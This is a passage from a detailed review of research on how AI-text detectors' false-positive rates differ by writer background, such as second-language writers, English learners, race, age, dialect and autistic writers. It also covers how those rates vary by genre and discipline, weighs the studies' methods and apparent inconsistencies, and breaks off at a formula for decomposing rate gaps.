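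The first finding bears most directly on Liang and colleagues' explanation, which was that second-language writers use a narrower range of words, making their text more predictable and so more likely to be flagged. In Czech, second-language writers' text was not more predictable. One possible reason is that learners' errors are themselves hard for a language model to predict, and Czech, with its many word endings, offers more chances to make them. Even without a systematic bias, an individual detector could still have different error rates for the two groups, and results for Czech do not show that a detector schools use on English is unbiased.

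### Scholarly writing

Researchers who write in English as a second language encounter AI-text detectors when journals screen their manuscripts. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025), published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on scholarly abstracts. The first experiment compared human abstracts with ones generated by ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental. The second used human abstracts that those two models had edited to make them easier to read. The study found trade-offs between accuracy and bias that disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines. This is the main evidence that the problem persisted after the detectors of early 2023, although DetectGPT dates from that year.

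The second experiment raises a question about what counts as an error. When a person writes an abstract and a language model polishes the English, a flag is correct in that a model produced some of the wording, but it can lead an editor to believe that a model wrote the abstract. Second-language writers have more reason to ask for this help, so a detector could flag them more often than native speakers even if its false-positive rates on unedited writing were the same for both groups.

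A study of letters to a dermatology journal measured the effect of polishing on AI detection. It compared letters from 2020 and 2024 by authors in three Asian countries where English is not the main language with letters by authors in the United States. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after a language model had polished them for readability. Shue, Jairath and Hu, who worked on the original study, report in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (2025) that this happened regardless of the authors' language background.

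So polishing mattered far more than who had written the letter. Du and Koga object that authors at US institutions are not all native speakers, since many grew up elsewhere. If the US group included many second-language writers, the comparison would understate any difference between native and non-native authors. But so few of the original letters were flagged that the difference could not have been large.

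Human editing can also change whether a detector flags a text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) showed this in *Style as a Confound*, using records from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. They collected 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, each in its original version and in a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. In this matched-text design, the author and content stay the same and only the English changes. The company's rules barred editors from using AI to rewrite text. The researchers ran 13 openly available detectors, converted each one's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged anything above 0.5.

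The table gives false-positive rates for some of the detectors on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as free of AI writing.

| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| GLTR | 99.8% | 99.9% |

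Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same period, such as a fall from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but the direction of change is the same for the detectors that changed most. Scores generally shifted more when documents were edited more heavily. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 for the most heavily edited fifth.

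Making the English more native lowered the scores on some detectors and raised them on others, whereas it should have lowered them on all of them if detectors penalised non-native English as such. A researcher who pays for editing would therefore reduce the risk of a false flag from MAGE but increase the risk from Fast-DetectGPT.

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts originally written by native speakers, so they cannot show that detectors flag second-language authors more often. The very high rates in the table need particular caution because, in the RAID benchmark figures that *Who Writes What* reproduces, the same RoBERTa detector flagged 6.6% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, and RADAR flagged 3.5%. Academic style, second-language English or differences in how the two teams ran the software could each have contributed to the gap. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which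 has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited manuscripts.

### Why the results disagree

The age of the detectors, the most obvious explanation, cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ. GLTR relies on GPT-2, as most of the detectors in the TOEFL study did, yet on the ICNALE essays it did worst on native speakers. The two studies also used different native speakers. Liang and colleagues compared TOEFL candidates with eighth-graders on a different assignment, whereas the ICNALE writers all answered the same questions. If eighth-graders' prose is unusually hard for a language model to predict, that would have widened the gap in the TOEFL study.

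A different comparison group would not have changed the 61% figure, however, because it depends on where the detectors' thresholds lay relative to the scores of those 91 essays. Liang and colleagues used each tool as supplied. The ICNALE researchers set each threshold so that the average false-positive rate was 5%, which ruled out a result like 61% for learners as a whole. Liang and colleagues therefore measured what a user of those tools would have experienced in 2023, while the ICNALE researchers measured which writers a detector ranks as more machine-like.

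Training data probably explains the low error rates at ETS. Its detectors were trained on human answers from people taking the same test, including second-language writers. They could keep false positives low without training on every kind of machine text. A classifier that Zu and colleagues trained only on human and GPT-3.5 essays missed 84 of 1,000 GPT-4 essays but wrongly flagged only 4 of 1,000 human ones. Hao likewise found that detectors trained on text from earlier OpenAI models were generally poor at recognising text from o4-mini and GPT-5. New language models can therefore cause a detector to miss more machine text without necessarily causing it to flag more human writing.

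Length alone is a weaker explanation. Turnitin objects that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, and Hao agrees that accuracy drops sharply on short responses. But the ETS proficiency-test essays were also short, and the detectors trained on them made few errors. Detectors seem most likely to misjudge short texts when the material is unfamiliar and the threshold was chosen for longer documents, as with the 50-word Kazakh excerpts that Ozaman tested.

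The remaining differences come from the writers. Second-language writers include elementary learners, fluent graduate students and scientists with paid editors, and the ICNALE and Wordvice results show that detectors can score their English quite differently. US schools use a narrower category, English-language learner, which leaves out many fluent bilingual students. Stowe and colleagues found that detectors tended to flag essays by students in this category more often.

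### Commercial detectors in current use

Most of the careful comparisons used open detectors or ones the researchers had built, while schools and publishers mainly buy commercial products. The companies publish their own figures, and Turnitin reports that its detector shows no statistically significant bias against English-language learners. It also says that in an evaluation of 800,000 documents, false positives were more common than it wanted on submissions under 300 words, so it raised the minimum length to 300. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven in the TOEFL study, and under the new minimum it would not have processed any of those essays.

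Turnitin has an interest in this result, and "no statistically significant bias" is a weaker claim than "no bias". Suppose a detector's true false-positive rates are 1% for native speakers and 2% for learners, and a company tests it on 500 essays from each group. The company would expect about 5 false flags for native speakers and 10 for learners. That difference would usually not be statistically significant, even though the learners' risk is double. The finding is informative only if it is reported with the number of essays and the range of differences between the groups that the data could not rule out.

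Few independent studies have tested commercial detectors on second-language writing, and their results do not all agree. The PeerJ study, which included GPTZero and ZeroGPT, found that errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers. The admissions study described earlier, which used GPTZero and Pangram, found no evidence of such a gap between international and domestic applicants. However, many international applicants grew up speaking English, some domestic applicants did not, and applicants to selective colleges are likely to be more proficient than second-language writers in general. A student still learning English in an ordinary school could face a higher risk than either group.

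## Which other groups of writers see different error rates?

False-positive rates also differ by race, income, age and dialect, but which group has the higher rate usually depends on the detector. The clearest exception is English-language learners in US schools. Most detectors in the largest study flagged them more often than their classmates, though most of these gaps were small.

### Sixteen detectors on US school essays

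Stowe and colleagues combined three collections of persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Of the 41,743 essays, non-White students wrote 26,665, economically disadvantaged students wrote 23,555 and English-language learners wrote 10,664. The 16 detectors include several versions of the same program, such as four versions of BiScope trained on different data. The researchers found each detector's equal-error threshold using 1,000 texts from a benchmark of student essays and machine-written counterparts.

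For each detector, they then fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from the writer's gender, race, English-learner status, and economic status, and the essay's length and perplexity. The coefficient for each attribute estimates its effect among essays that are alike in the other properties.

With so many essays, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the researchers also measured effect size. They used dominance analysis, which calculates how much of the regression's predictive power comes from each attribute, and treated a share above 5% as meaningful. Of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute, only 12 were both significant and above 5%.

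| Writers compared | Detectors flagging the first group significantly more | Detectors flagging the second group significantly more | Effects that were also sizeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners / others | 10 | 2 | 4 / 0 |
| Economically disadvantaged / others | 5 | 8 | 2 / 3 |
| Non-White / White | 5 | 8 | 1 / 1 |
| Girls / boys | 5 | 4 | 1 / 0 |

English-learner status is the only attribute for which more than one detector showed a sizeable effect and all the sizeable effects were in the same direction. Most of the raw gaps were still small. Learners' average score was higher by 0.180 on one version of the DeTeCtive detector, 0.143 on Ghostbuster and 0.135 on ZipPy, but the two groups' averages differed by less than 0.05 on the other 13 detectors.

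Two features of the study complicate this result. The regression controlled for perplexity, so if learners' essays are flagged more often because they are more predictable, it removed part of the gap it was meant to measure. The raw gap is the better measure of harm, because a false accusation harms a student just as much when perplexity explains the flag. The essays also came from different assignments, which the regression did not control for. One of the three collections, ELLIPSE, contains only learners' essays (6,482 before the researchers removed duplicates), so some of the apparent effect of being a learner could be an effect of the essay question.

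The pattern for economic status is less expected. Eight detectors flagged essays by disadvantaged students less often, and five flagged them more often. Four of the eight are versions of BiScope and two are versions of Fast-DetectGPT, so the eight results are not independent. The paper's tables conflict for two of the five, Binoculars and RADAR. In the regression, they flagged disadvantaged students more often, but in a breakdown into smaller groups, they flagged better-off students more often. A school could not predict from this study which group its own detector would flag more often.

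Six of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 on the benchmark (ZipPy's was 0.262), so they tended to score human essays as more machine-like than machine essays. These six accounted for half of the 12 sizeable effects, including two of the four for English learners. Desklib, a trained classifier with the best AUROC (0.994), showed almost no gaps, with average scores differing between groups by 0.007 or less on all four attributes.

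Stowe and colleagues found that detectors with a higher AUROC tended to make errors that were harder to predict from the regression (a correlation of −0.49), and they suggest that better detectors may be less biased. This is plausible, but with 16 detectors, the correlation just misses significance at the 5% level. The regression also includes length and perplexity, so a detector's errors could be predictable even if it treats all groups of students the same.

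### Race and English-learner status together

Stowe and colleagues also divided the students into 16 groups, one for every combination of the four attributes, and compared each group with everyone else. They report that seven detectors misclassified non-White English learners more often, while only one misclassified White English learners more often. They conclude from this that race matters more than the regression suggested.

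Their detailed results support a weaker claim. Six detectors have higher error rates for at least one group of non-White learners. The seventh, Binoculars, has a lower rate for one such group, although the conflict over its results on economic status leaves some doubt about the direction. Four of the six ranked worse than chance on the benchmark. The other two, Ghostbuster (AUROC 0.667) and Glimpse (0.948), did better than chance and clearly flagged non-White learners more often. Glimpse's gaps were 3 to 7 percentage points.

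The group sizes also make the contrast with White learners look sharper than it is. Non-White learners wrote 9,443 essays and White learners wrote 1,221, and the study split each set into four groups by gender and economic status. For a detector with a false-positive rate of about 20%, a gap would have to be roughly 9 points to be significant under the study's strict test in an average-sized group of White learners, but only about 3.4 points in an average-sized group of non-White learners. Glimpse could therefore have had the same gap for both and still produced a significant result only for the non-White learners.

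The study compared White learners and non-White learners each with the rest of the students, but comparing the two groups directly would be a better test. Its finding that the problem is worse for boys has a similar weakness. Three detectors had significant differences for non-White boys learning English but not for girls in the same group. One of the three was Binoculars, whose rate was lower, and the other two had ranked texts less accurately than chance. Glimpse's gaps were larger for girls.

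In the same breakdown, nine detectors flagged White girls who were neither English learners nor economically disadvantaged more often than other students. The paper's conclusions leave this out. Fewer detectors showed such a gap for non-White learners, though some of the gaps were tiny and many of the nine detectors are related.

When Stowe and colleagues separated the non-White students into five groups, most detectors with a reported difference flagged essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students more often and essays by Black students less often. Combining both groups into one "non-White" category would partly cancel these differences. The 208 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students were too few to tell whether detectors flagged them at a different rate.

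### BAID's school essays

*BAID* covers more kinds of writers but fewer detectors. It has 208,166 text pairs in 41 subgroups, defined by demographics, school grade, age, dialect, formality, politics and topic. For each human text, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a counterpart in a similar style, and the researchers kept only pairs that were close in meaning. They ran four open detectors (Desklib, E5, RADAR and ZipPy) at their default thresholds, all of which are also in Stowe and colleagues' study.

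The benchmark reports precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, and describes them as results on human-written texts only. Recall is calculated from human texts alone, as the share that a detector correctly labels human, so subtracting it from 100% gives the false-positive rate. But if precision were also calculated from human texts alone, every "human" label would be right and precision would always be 100%. The reported precision figures run from 1% to 99%, which makes sense only if they include the machine-written counterparts. For example, Desklib labeled 84% of girls' essays and about 1% of the machine counterparts as human, which gives a precision of 84/(84 + 1), or about 99%, close to the reported 98%.

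Low precision in BAID can therefore mean that a detector missed machine text, which does not harm human writers. So the false-positive rates below come from recall alone.

| Writers | Desklib | E5 | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 79% | 35% | 83% |
| Black | 13% | 71% | 34% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 77% | 35% | 82% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 18% | 81% | 36% | 85% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 35% | 83% | 39% | 87% |
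| With a disability | 19% | conflicting | 35% | 74% |
| Without a disability | 16% | conflicting | 34% | 85% |

All four detectors flagged Asian students slightly more often, and Black students slightly less often, than White students. This matches the general pattern in Stowe and colleagues' results, although in their study E5 tended to flag Black students more and Asian students less. The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two studies share detectors and essays. BAID's school essays come from ASAP 2.0, one of the three collections that Stowe and colleagues used.

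American Indian and Alaska Native students have the highest error rates. On Desklib, their rate was two and a half times that of White students, but the difference was much smaller on the other three detectors. BAID lists only 184 samples for this group, so the difference is worth testing on a larger sample.

For most groups, the overall error rate is a bigger problem than the gap between groups. Neither E5 nor ZipPy is usable on school essays at its default threshold. E5 wrongly flagged around three-quarters of the human essays. ZipPy flagged about 85% of girls' essays but only 47% of the machine-written counterparts.

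Desklib is usable, and its results show how much a threshold can matter. In BAID, it wrongly flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other students'. At the threshold Stowe and colleagues chose, its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.001. The samples were not identical, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. Within BAID, Desklib's false-positive rate also varied between samples drawn from the same source, ASAP 2.0. It was about 15% in the comparison by gender but 7% to 11% in four of the five school grades. Gaps of a few points between groups are no larger than this variation.

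### Older bloggers

BAID's age comparison uses posts by bloggers aged 13 to 48. Desklib's false-positive rate rose steadily with age, from 8% for teenagers to 12% for people in their twenties, 14% in their thirties and 20% in their forties. E5's rose from 45% to 72%. RADAR's had no steady trend, and ZipPy classified nearly all text as human-written, including text written by machines.

Desklib and E5 also caught more of the machine-written counterparts of older bloggers' posts. Desklib caught 49% of the counterparts of teenagers' posts and 62% of those for bloggers in their forties. So scores seem to rise with the blogger's age for both human and machine texts, like the shifted bell curves in the college example. Older and younger bloggers may also differ in their topics and post lengths, and BAID did not separate these influences from age.

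### Dialect and informal English

BAID reports its worst results for dialect and slang. The detector Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of human-written texts in African American English, 74% in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) and 65% in Standard American English. It flagged only 66% of machine-written texts imitating African American English, a lower rate than for the human-written ones.

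The 15-point gap between African American and Standard American English may not be caused by dialect. The African American English came from a study of social media, the Singlish from a collection of text messages, and the Standard American English from a third dataset, so the texts could also differ in length, subject and medium. Desklib's false-positive rate on the Standard American English texts was more than four times its rate on White students' essays, which suggests that it tends to wrongly flag very short, casual texts in any dialect.

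The results for the other detectors are inconclusive. E5 wrongly flagged 65% of the human-written Singlish texts and 3% of those in Standard American English, but it caught almost none of the machine-written texts in either variety. BAID's tables for RADAR contradict each other. The table for human texts gives a false-positive rate of 28% on Standard American English, while the precision in the table for machine texts implies a rate near 99%.

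BAID's test of formality is better designed. It starts from 820 pairs of sentences, each with one version in Gen Z slang and one in formal English. The meaning stays roughly the same within each pair, so this matched-text design could isolate the effect of slang. Desklib wrongly flagged 88% of the slang sentences. Its rate for the formal versions is 59% in one table, but the precision reported in another implies about 98%. Desklib therefore either penalised slang heavily or slightly favoured it, depending on which table is right. BAID also lists 3,280 samples for each style, four times the number of sentence pairs in the source, so the evidence comes from fewer than 3,280 distinct sentences per style.

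Another test of dialect found almost no false flags. *Amplifying, Not Learning* set a trained detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of machine texts, then measured how often it wrongly flagged human ones. The rate was about 0.1% each for African American English, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and essays by learners of English, and 8.0% for formal essays by native speakers. At the detector's default threshold, the rate for Hinglish was 46.5%.

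This result shows that a detector need not misclassify dialect, but it covers only one detector, which the researcher trained. Another product could still have a high false-positive rate at the threshold its users receive. A convincing test of dialect would run the same messages, each written by people in two dialects, through a detector that works reasonably well on texts of that length.

### Autistic and other neurodivergent writers

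Many people believe that detectors are more likely to flag writers who are autistic or otherwise neurodivergent. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* (2024) describes a student named Olmsted whose professor falsely accused her of using AI. She attributes the detector's flag to her formulaic writing style, which she connects with being autistic. The students, academics and developers Bloomberg interviewed thought such writers were probably at higher risk. Their reasoning is plausible, but interviews cannot establish an error rate.

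Chambers and Kelley (2026) made the first formal test of the idea in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with a similar personal style. They used one post per author and ran them all through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a statistically significant difference of five flags per 1,000 posts. After the researchers adjusted for perplexity, sentence length and other features, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums.

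The forum a person posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic. Some people in the autism forums were relatives of autistic people, and some in the general forums were surely autistic, even though the researchers removed posts that mentioned autism and authors who appeared in both groups. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. That would be true if the mixing were the only flaw, but the two sets of forums also cover different subjects, which could widen or narrow the measured gap.

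Some posts were written after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags might have been correct. This probably did not inflate the results much, since posts from 2020 onward drew fewer flags than older ones in the equal-length test. Posts from the autism forums were also about as unpredictable as the others, if not slightly more so, which contradicts the usual explanation that the gap comes from more predictable writing.

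The study is reasonable evidence of a small gap in one outdated detector on informal posts. Other evidence about neurodivergent writers is thinner. In *AI Detection's High False Positive Rates and the Psychological and Material Impacts* (2024), Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman ran a small collection of their own writing through several popular detectors and found far more false positives than the companies advertise. They suggest that their neurodivergence may have contributed, but with only two writers, that effect can't be separated from everything else about their style. A post from the International Center for Academic Integrity says that research "confirms" significantly higher false-positive rates for neurodivergent students, but the published measurements do not support such a strong statement.

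Detector companies may not have the records to check whether their error rates differ for neurodivergent writers. Turnitin has no medical histories for students and does not train its detector specifically on neurodivergent students' writing, according to a copy of Bloomberg's report in the AI Incident Database.

For disability more broadly, BAID's results are mixed. Desklib flagged students with disabilities 3 percentage points more often than other students, RADAR flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and ZipPy flagged students with disabilities 11 points less often. For E5, the table of human texts gives false-positive rates of 81% for students with disabilities and 63% for others, but the table of machine texts implies the reverse. The category also combines different conditions, many of which may not affect writing.

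Discipline rates are a poor substitute for measured error rates. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, parents of students with disabilities were more likely to say their child had been disciplined for using AI, LAist reports. Students with disabilities were also more likely to use generative AI, and 72% said they had. More discipline could reflect more use, more false accusations or stricter treatment of the same behaviour.

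### Human readers

When a school stops using detectors, teachers still judge whether students wrote their essays. To see whether people show the same biases as detectors, Stowe and colleagues gave three experts in detecting synthetic media a share of 800 texts. Half were student essays, and half were continuations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from an essay's first 20 tokens. The experts' accuracy was 49%, 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing. None of them showed a significant difference by gender, race, English-learner status or economic status.

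The experts' results are weak evidence that people are less biased than detectors. Each expert judged between 231 and 318 texts, so an even split would leave roughly 65 human essays on each side of a comparison. With so few essays, a gap would need to be about 23 percentage points to be significant at the study's 1% level. The largest gap was 18 points, for an expert who labelled better-off students' writing as machine-generated more often. That is larger than most of the detector gaps that the study counted as significant.

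Some other readers have done much better than these three. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 non-fiction articles, but also a Japanese web survey in which participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers' ratings of how likely essays were to be AI-written had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels. None of these figures is broken down by the writer's background, so they do not show whether skilled readers make more mistakes about some groups.

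Stowe and colleagues' experts also saw only the text, whereas a teacher usually knows who wrote it. In a 2023 survey of US teenagers that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White or Latino teenagers. Most detectors with a measured difference flagged Black students less often, so detector errors alone probably don't explain the gap. Teachers may be quicker to suspect Black students or to act on a flag against them, but a survey of accusations can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many of the accusations were false.

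## Do detector errors depend on topic, genre and setting?

Some differences in detector error rates between groups of writers may come from the kinds of text they produce. Error rates often vary far more between kinds of text than between topics within one kind, and the texts that one detector handles well can be where another makes the most errors.

Researchers often use "domain" for four different properties of a text: its subject matter; its genre, such as a review or a lab report; its register, from slang to formal prose; and its production conditions, such as a strict brief, a template or an editor. If a chemistry student writes a formal lab report on a set template, then texts a friend about the same experiment, the subject stays the same but the other three properties change.

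### Topics within one collection of blogs

*BAID*, the benchmark of paired human and machine texts, sorts blog posts from a single archive into ten topics, most with about 5,000 posts. The Desklib detector's false-positive rate ranged from 10% for the topic "Student" to 15% for communication and media. It varied more with the blogger's age, from 8% to 20%.

E5 varied more by topic, from 49% for "Student" to 68% for law. But labels such as "Student" and "Unknown" seem to describe the blogger's occupation, not the subject of each post. Students are mostly young, and E5 flagged teenagers' posts least often, so age could explain part of the gap between topics. Isolating the effect of subject matter would require the same people to write about several subjects.

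Topic made more difference to misses. Desklib caught 57% of the machine-written counterparts of "Student" posts and 76% of those for law.

### Essays, blogs, articles and messages

Differences between genres in *BAID* are much larger. The table gives the range of false-positive rates across genders for school essays, across topics for blogs, and across political leanings for articles.

| Human texts | Desklib | E5 | RADAR | ZipPy |
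|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 15–16% | 75–83% | 34–36% | 84–85% |
| Blog posts | 10–15% | 49–68% | 71–78% | 2–5% |
| Political articles | 5–11% | 92–97% | 1% | 17–19% |

Desklib had its lowest false-positive rate on articles, while E5 had its highest on them. Some of the low rates are not evidence of accuracy, because the detector flagged almost nothing. RADAR caught at most 5% of machine-written articles, and ZipPy caught at most 7% of machine-written blog posts.

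Desklib did far worse on informal messages than on essays, wrongly flagging 65% to 88% of the messages in the tests of dialect and slang. The messages are also much shorter than the essays and come from different sources, so *BAID* cannot isolate the effect of genre or informality.

### Commercial detectors on six genres

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, half of them excerpts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage. For each detector and genre, the researchers chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

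| Genre | Passages | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.AI | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53% |

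Each commercial detector had its highest false-positive rate on one of the two kinds of review, which are also the shortest texts. These rates reflect small numbers of false positives. GPTZero's 2.4% is about five of 200 Amazon reviews, and Pangram's 0.5% is one.

With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 passages, so it had no genre gap. The gap appeared when the researchers lowered its threshold for restaurant reviews to 0.002, which caught more machine-written reviews but also produced a few false flags. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.7% of passages overall with any single threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and about the same share with separate thresholds for each genre, so its higher rate on Amazon reviews would probably appear in ordinary use.

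At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written, far more than it did in the RAID benchmark, so its ranking of genres is weak evidence.

Jabarian and Imas also capped false positives at 0.5% of all human passages and measured how much machine text each detector still caught. The share of machine passages missed depended on which language model had written them.

| Detector | Missed under a 0.5% cap | Missed under a 1% cap |
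|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.AI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's detection rate collapsed under the 0.5% cap on false positives because about 14 human passages, or 0.7%, seem to have received the same top score as most of the machine text. No threshold could exclude those 14 without also excluding that machine text, so GPTZero could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. A 1% cap allowed the 14 false positives, and GPTZero then caught nearly all the machine text.

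The cap applies to the six genres together. It allows about ten false flags, and if all ten fell on restaurant reviews, 10% of honest reviewers would be flagged. Jabarian and Imas do not break down the capped results by genre, so we cannot tell how even Pangram's few remaining errors are distributed.

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products on human writing at their default settings, counting only a clear "AI" verdict as a flag. According to The Decoder, the 495 passages came from 99 authors and were evenly split between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.AI flagged 19, or 3.8%. With only 165 passages per genre, a detector that flagged none could still wrongly flag up to about 1.8% of human writing in any one genre.

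Differences are much larger when a detector is run on pages from across the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on 5.1 million pages and Binoculars on those in English. They assumed that most flags on pages from before 2022 were false positives. Open Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

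The study's statistical model also estimates how far each detector's detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate on different kinds of page. For open Pangram on English-language pages, the difference ranged from 58 to 97 percentage points, depending on the page's length, the type of site, how well connected the site was and whether the page was bilingual. Because the model assumes a single detection rate for all these pages, the range must come from false-positive rates, which differ by as much as 39 points between the best and worst combinations of these characteristics. For Binoculars, the estimated difference was close to zero on every kind of page, meaning that it flagged human and machine pages about equally often. Its lower false-positive rate on .com sites is therefore not evidence that it works better there.

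### Academic disciplines

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compares disciplines while holding genre roughly constant. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They ran Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts with a threshold of 0.5.

Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts, but the results for recent ones varied sharply.

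| Discipline | Abstracts, 2023–2025 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% |

The paper concludes that detector errors vary by discipline, but its older abstracts suggest otherwise. If Pangram wrongly flagged 26.6% of human-written theology abstracts, it should have flagged about 20 of the 74 from 2013–2015, but it flagged none. The recent flags more likely reflect real use of language models, unless scholars' style has changed a great deal. The older sample is too small to rule out a modest gap between disciplines, since zero flags in 74 abstracts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%.

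The detectors may also catch machine edits more often in some disciplines than in others. When the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash improve the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% of the edited abstracts in theology and 74% in chemistry. If it caught AI-edited work at these rates and had no false positives, its flags on the original abstracts would imply that about 29% in theology and 3% in chemistry involved AI. Uneven detection therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

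Scores for the recent abstracts and their Gemini rewrites tended to be higher when the text had more words of ten or more characters and more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35), and slightly lower when it had more numbers and symbols. These correlations combine the original abstracts with the rewrites, so they could partly reflect Gemini's style. They do not show that long words cause false flags on human writing.

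### The conditions of writing

A strict brief or a house template can make text more uniform, and so can a language model. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of 1,882 Russian documents, tried to measure the effect of writing conditions separately from that of authorship. Four language models each wrote texts on 45 tasks under three briefs: a neutral one, a strict editorial one, and one that told the model to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Each comparison changed only the brief and kept the same model and task.

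The study scored every text using an index of style features, a trained classifier, the text's predictability to a Russian language model, and a grader's rating. Compared with the neutral brief, the instruction to avoid machine-like features made texts look less machine-like on the first three measures but more machine-like to the grader. All four effects were statistically significant, but the grader's was only half a point on a 100-point scale, while its three ratings of the same text typically differed by almost five points.

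Formatting accounted for much of the result. The style index fell by 1.8 points out of 100, but without the formatting features it rose by 2.0. In one machine-written document, removing the bold markers did not change any characters in the processed text, but it caused the software to treat some headings as ordinary prose. All six versions of the classifier that the researcher could apply to the document then labeled it human instead of machine. This was an extreme case. Across a panel of 60 documents, the same change flipped only about 2% of the classifier's decisions.

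The study also ran the classifier on 803 human texts from before 2022, using 18 overlapping splits of the documents into training and test sets. The median false-positive rate was 3.8%.

| Human genre | Median false-positive rate | Highest rate in any division |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 6.6% | 52% |
| Free-form prose | 6.4% | 13% |
| Translations | 3.4% | 12% |
| Marketing text for search engines | 2.6% | 38% |
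| News | 1.3% | 7% |

The rates of 52% and 38% come from the split that kept all marketing text out of training. Marketing was the only genre with both human and machine examples, and the study always reserved scientific papers, news and translations for testing. The only human writing the classifier trained on was therefore apparently free-form prose. If so, its errors on scientific papers reflect the narrow training set as much as they reflect scientific writing.

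The effects of genre and register cannot be separated in the human texts, because every text labelled formal was a scientific paper and every scientific paper had that label. The effects of genre and source cannot be separated either. Within news, the median rate was 3.3% for one source and zero for two others. No source supplied both human and machine texts, so a model given only each text's source could distinguish human from machine texts perfectly. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* similarly warns that a high benchmark score may reflect topic, genre, length or how researchers collected the texts.

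Park and colleagues' study of professional editing is a cleaner test of how production conditions affect detector errors on human writing, because the author and content stayed the same. Errors also depend on the setting, because the institution using the detector decides whether a "mixed" label counts as a flag. That choice made a large difference in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*.

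### How a genre gap becomes a gap between writers

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of lab reports and 1% of personal essays, whoever writes them. If lab reports make up 80% of one group's work and 20% of another's, and personal essays make up the rest, the first group's false-positive rate is 3.4% and the second's is 1.6%. The first group is wrongly flagged more than twice as often, even though the detector has the same false-positive rate for both groups within each genre.

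Usually both kinds of gap could be present. Suppose the detector flags 5% of the first group's lab reports instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged. The first group's overall rate becomes 4.2%, and the gap grows to 2.6 percentage points. A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 divides such a gap into two parts:

gap = Σ (average share × difference in rates) + Σ (average rate × difference in shares)

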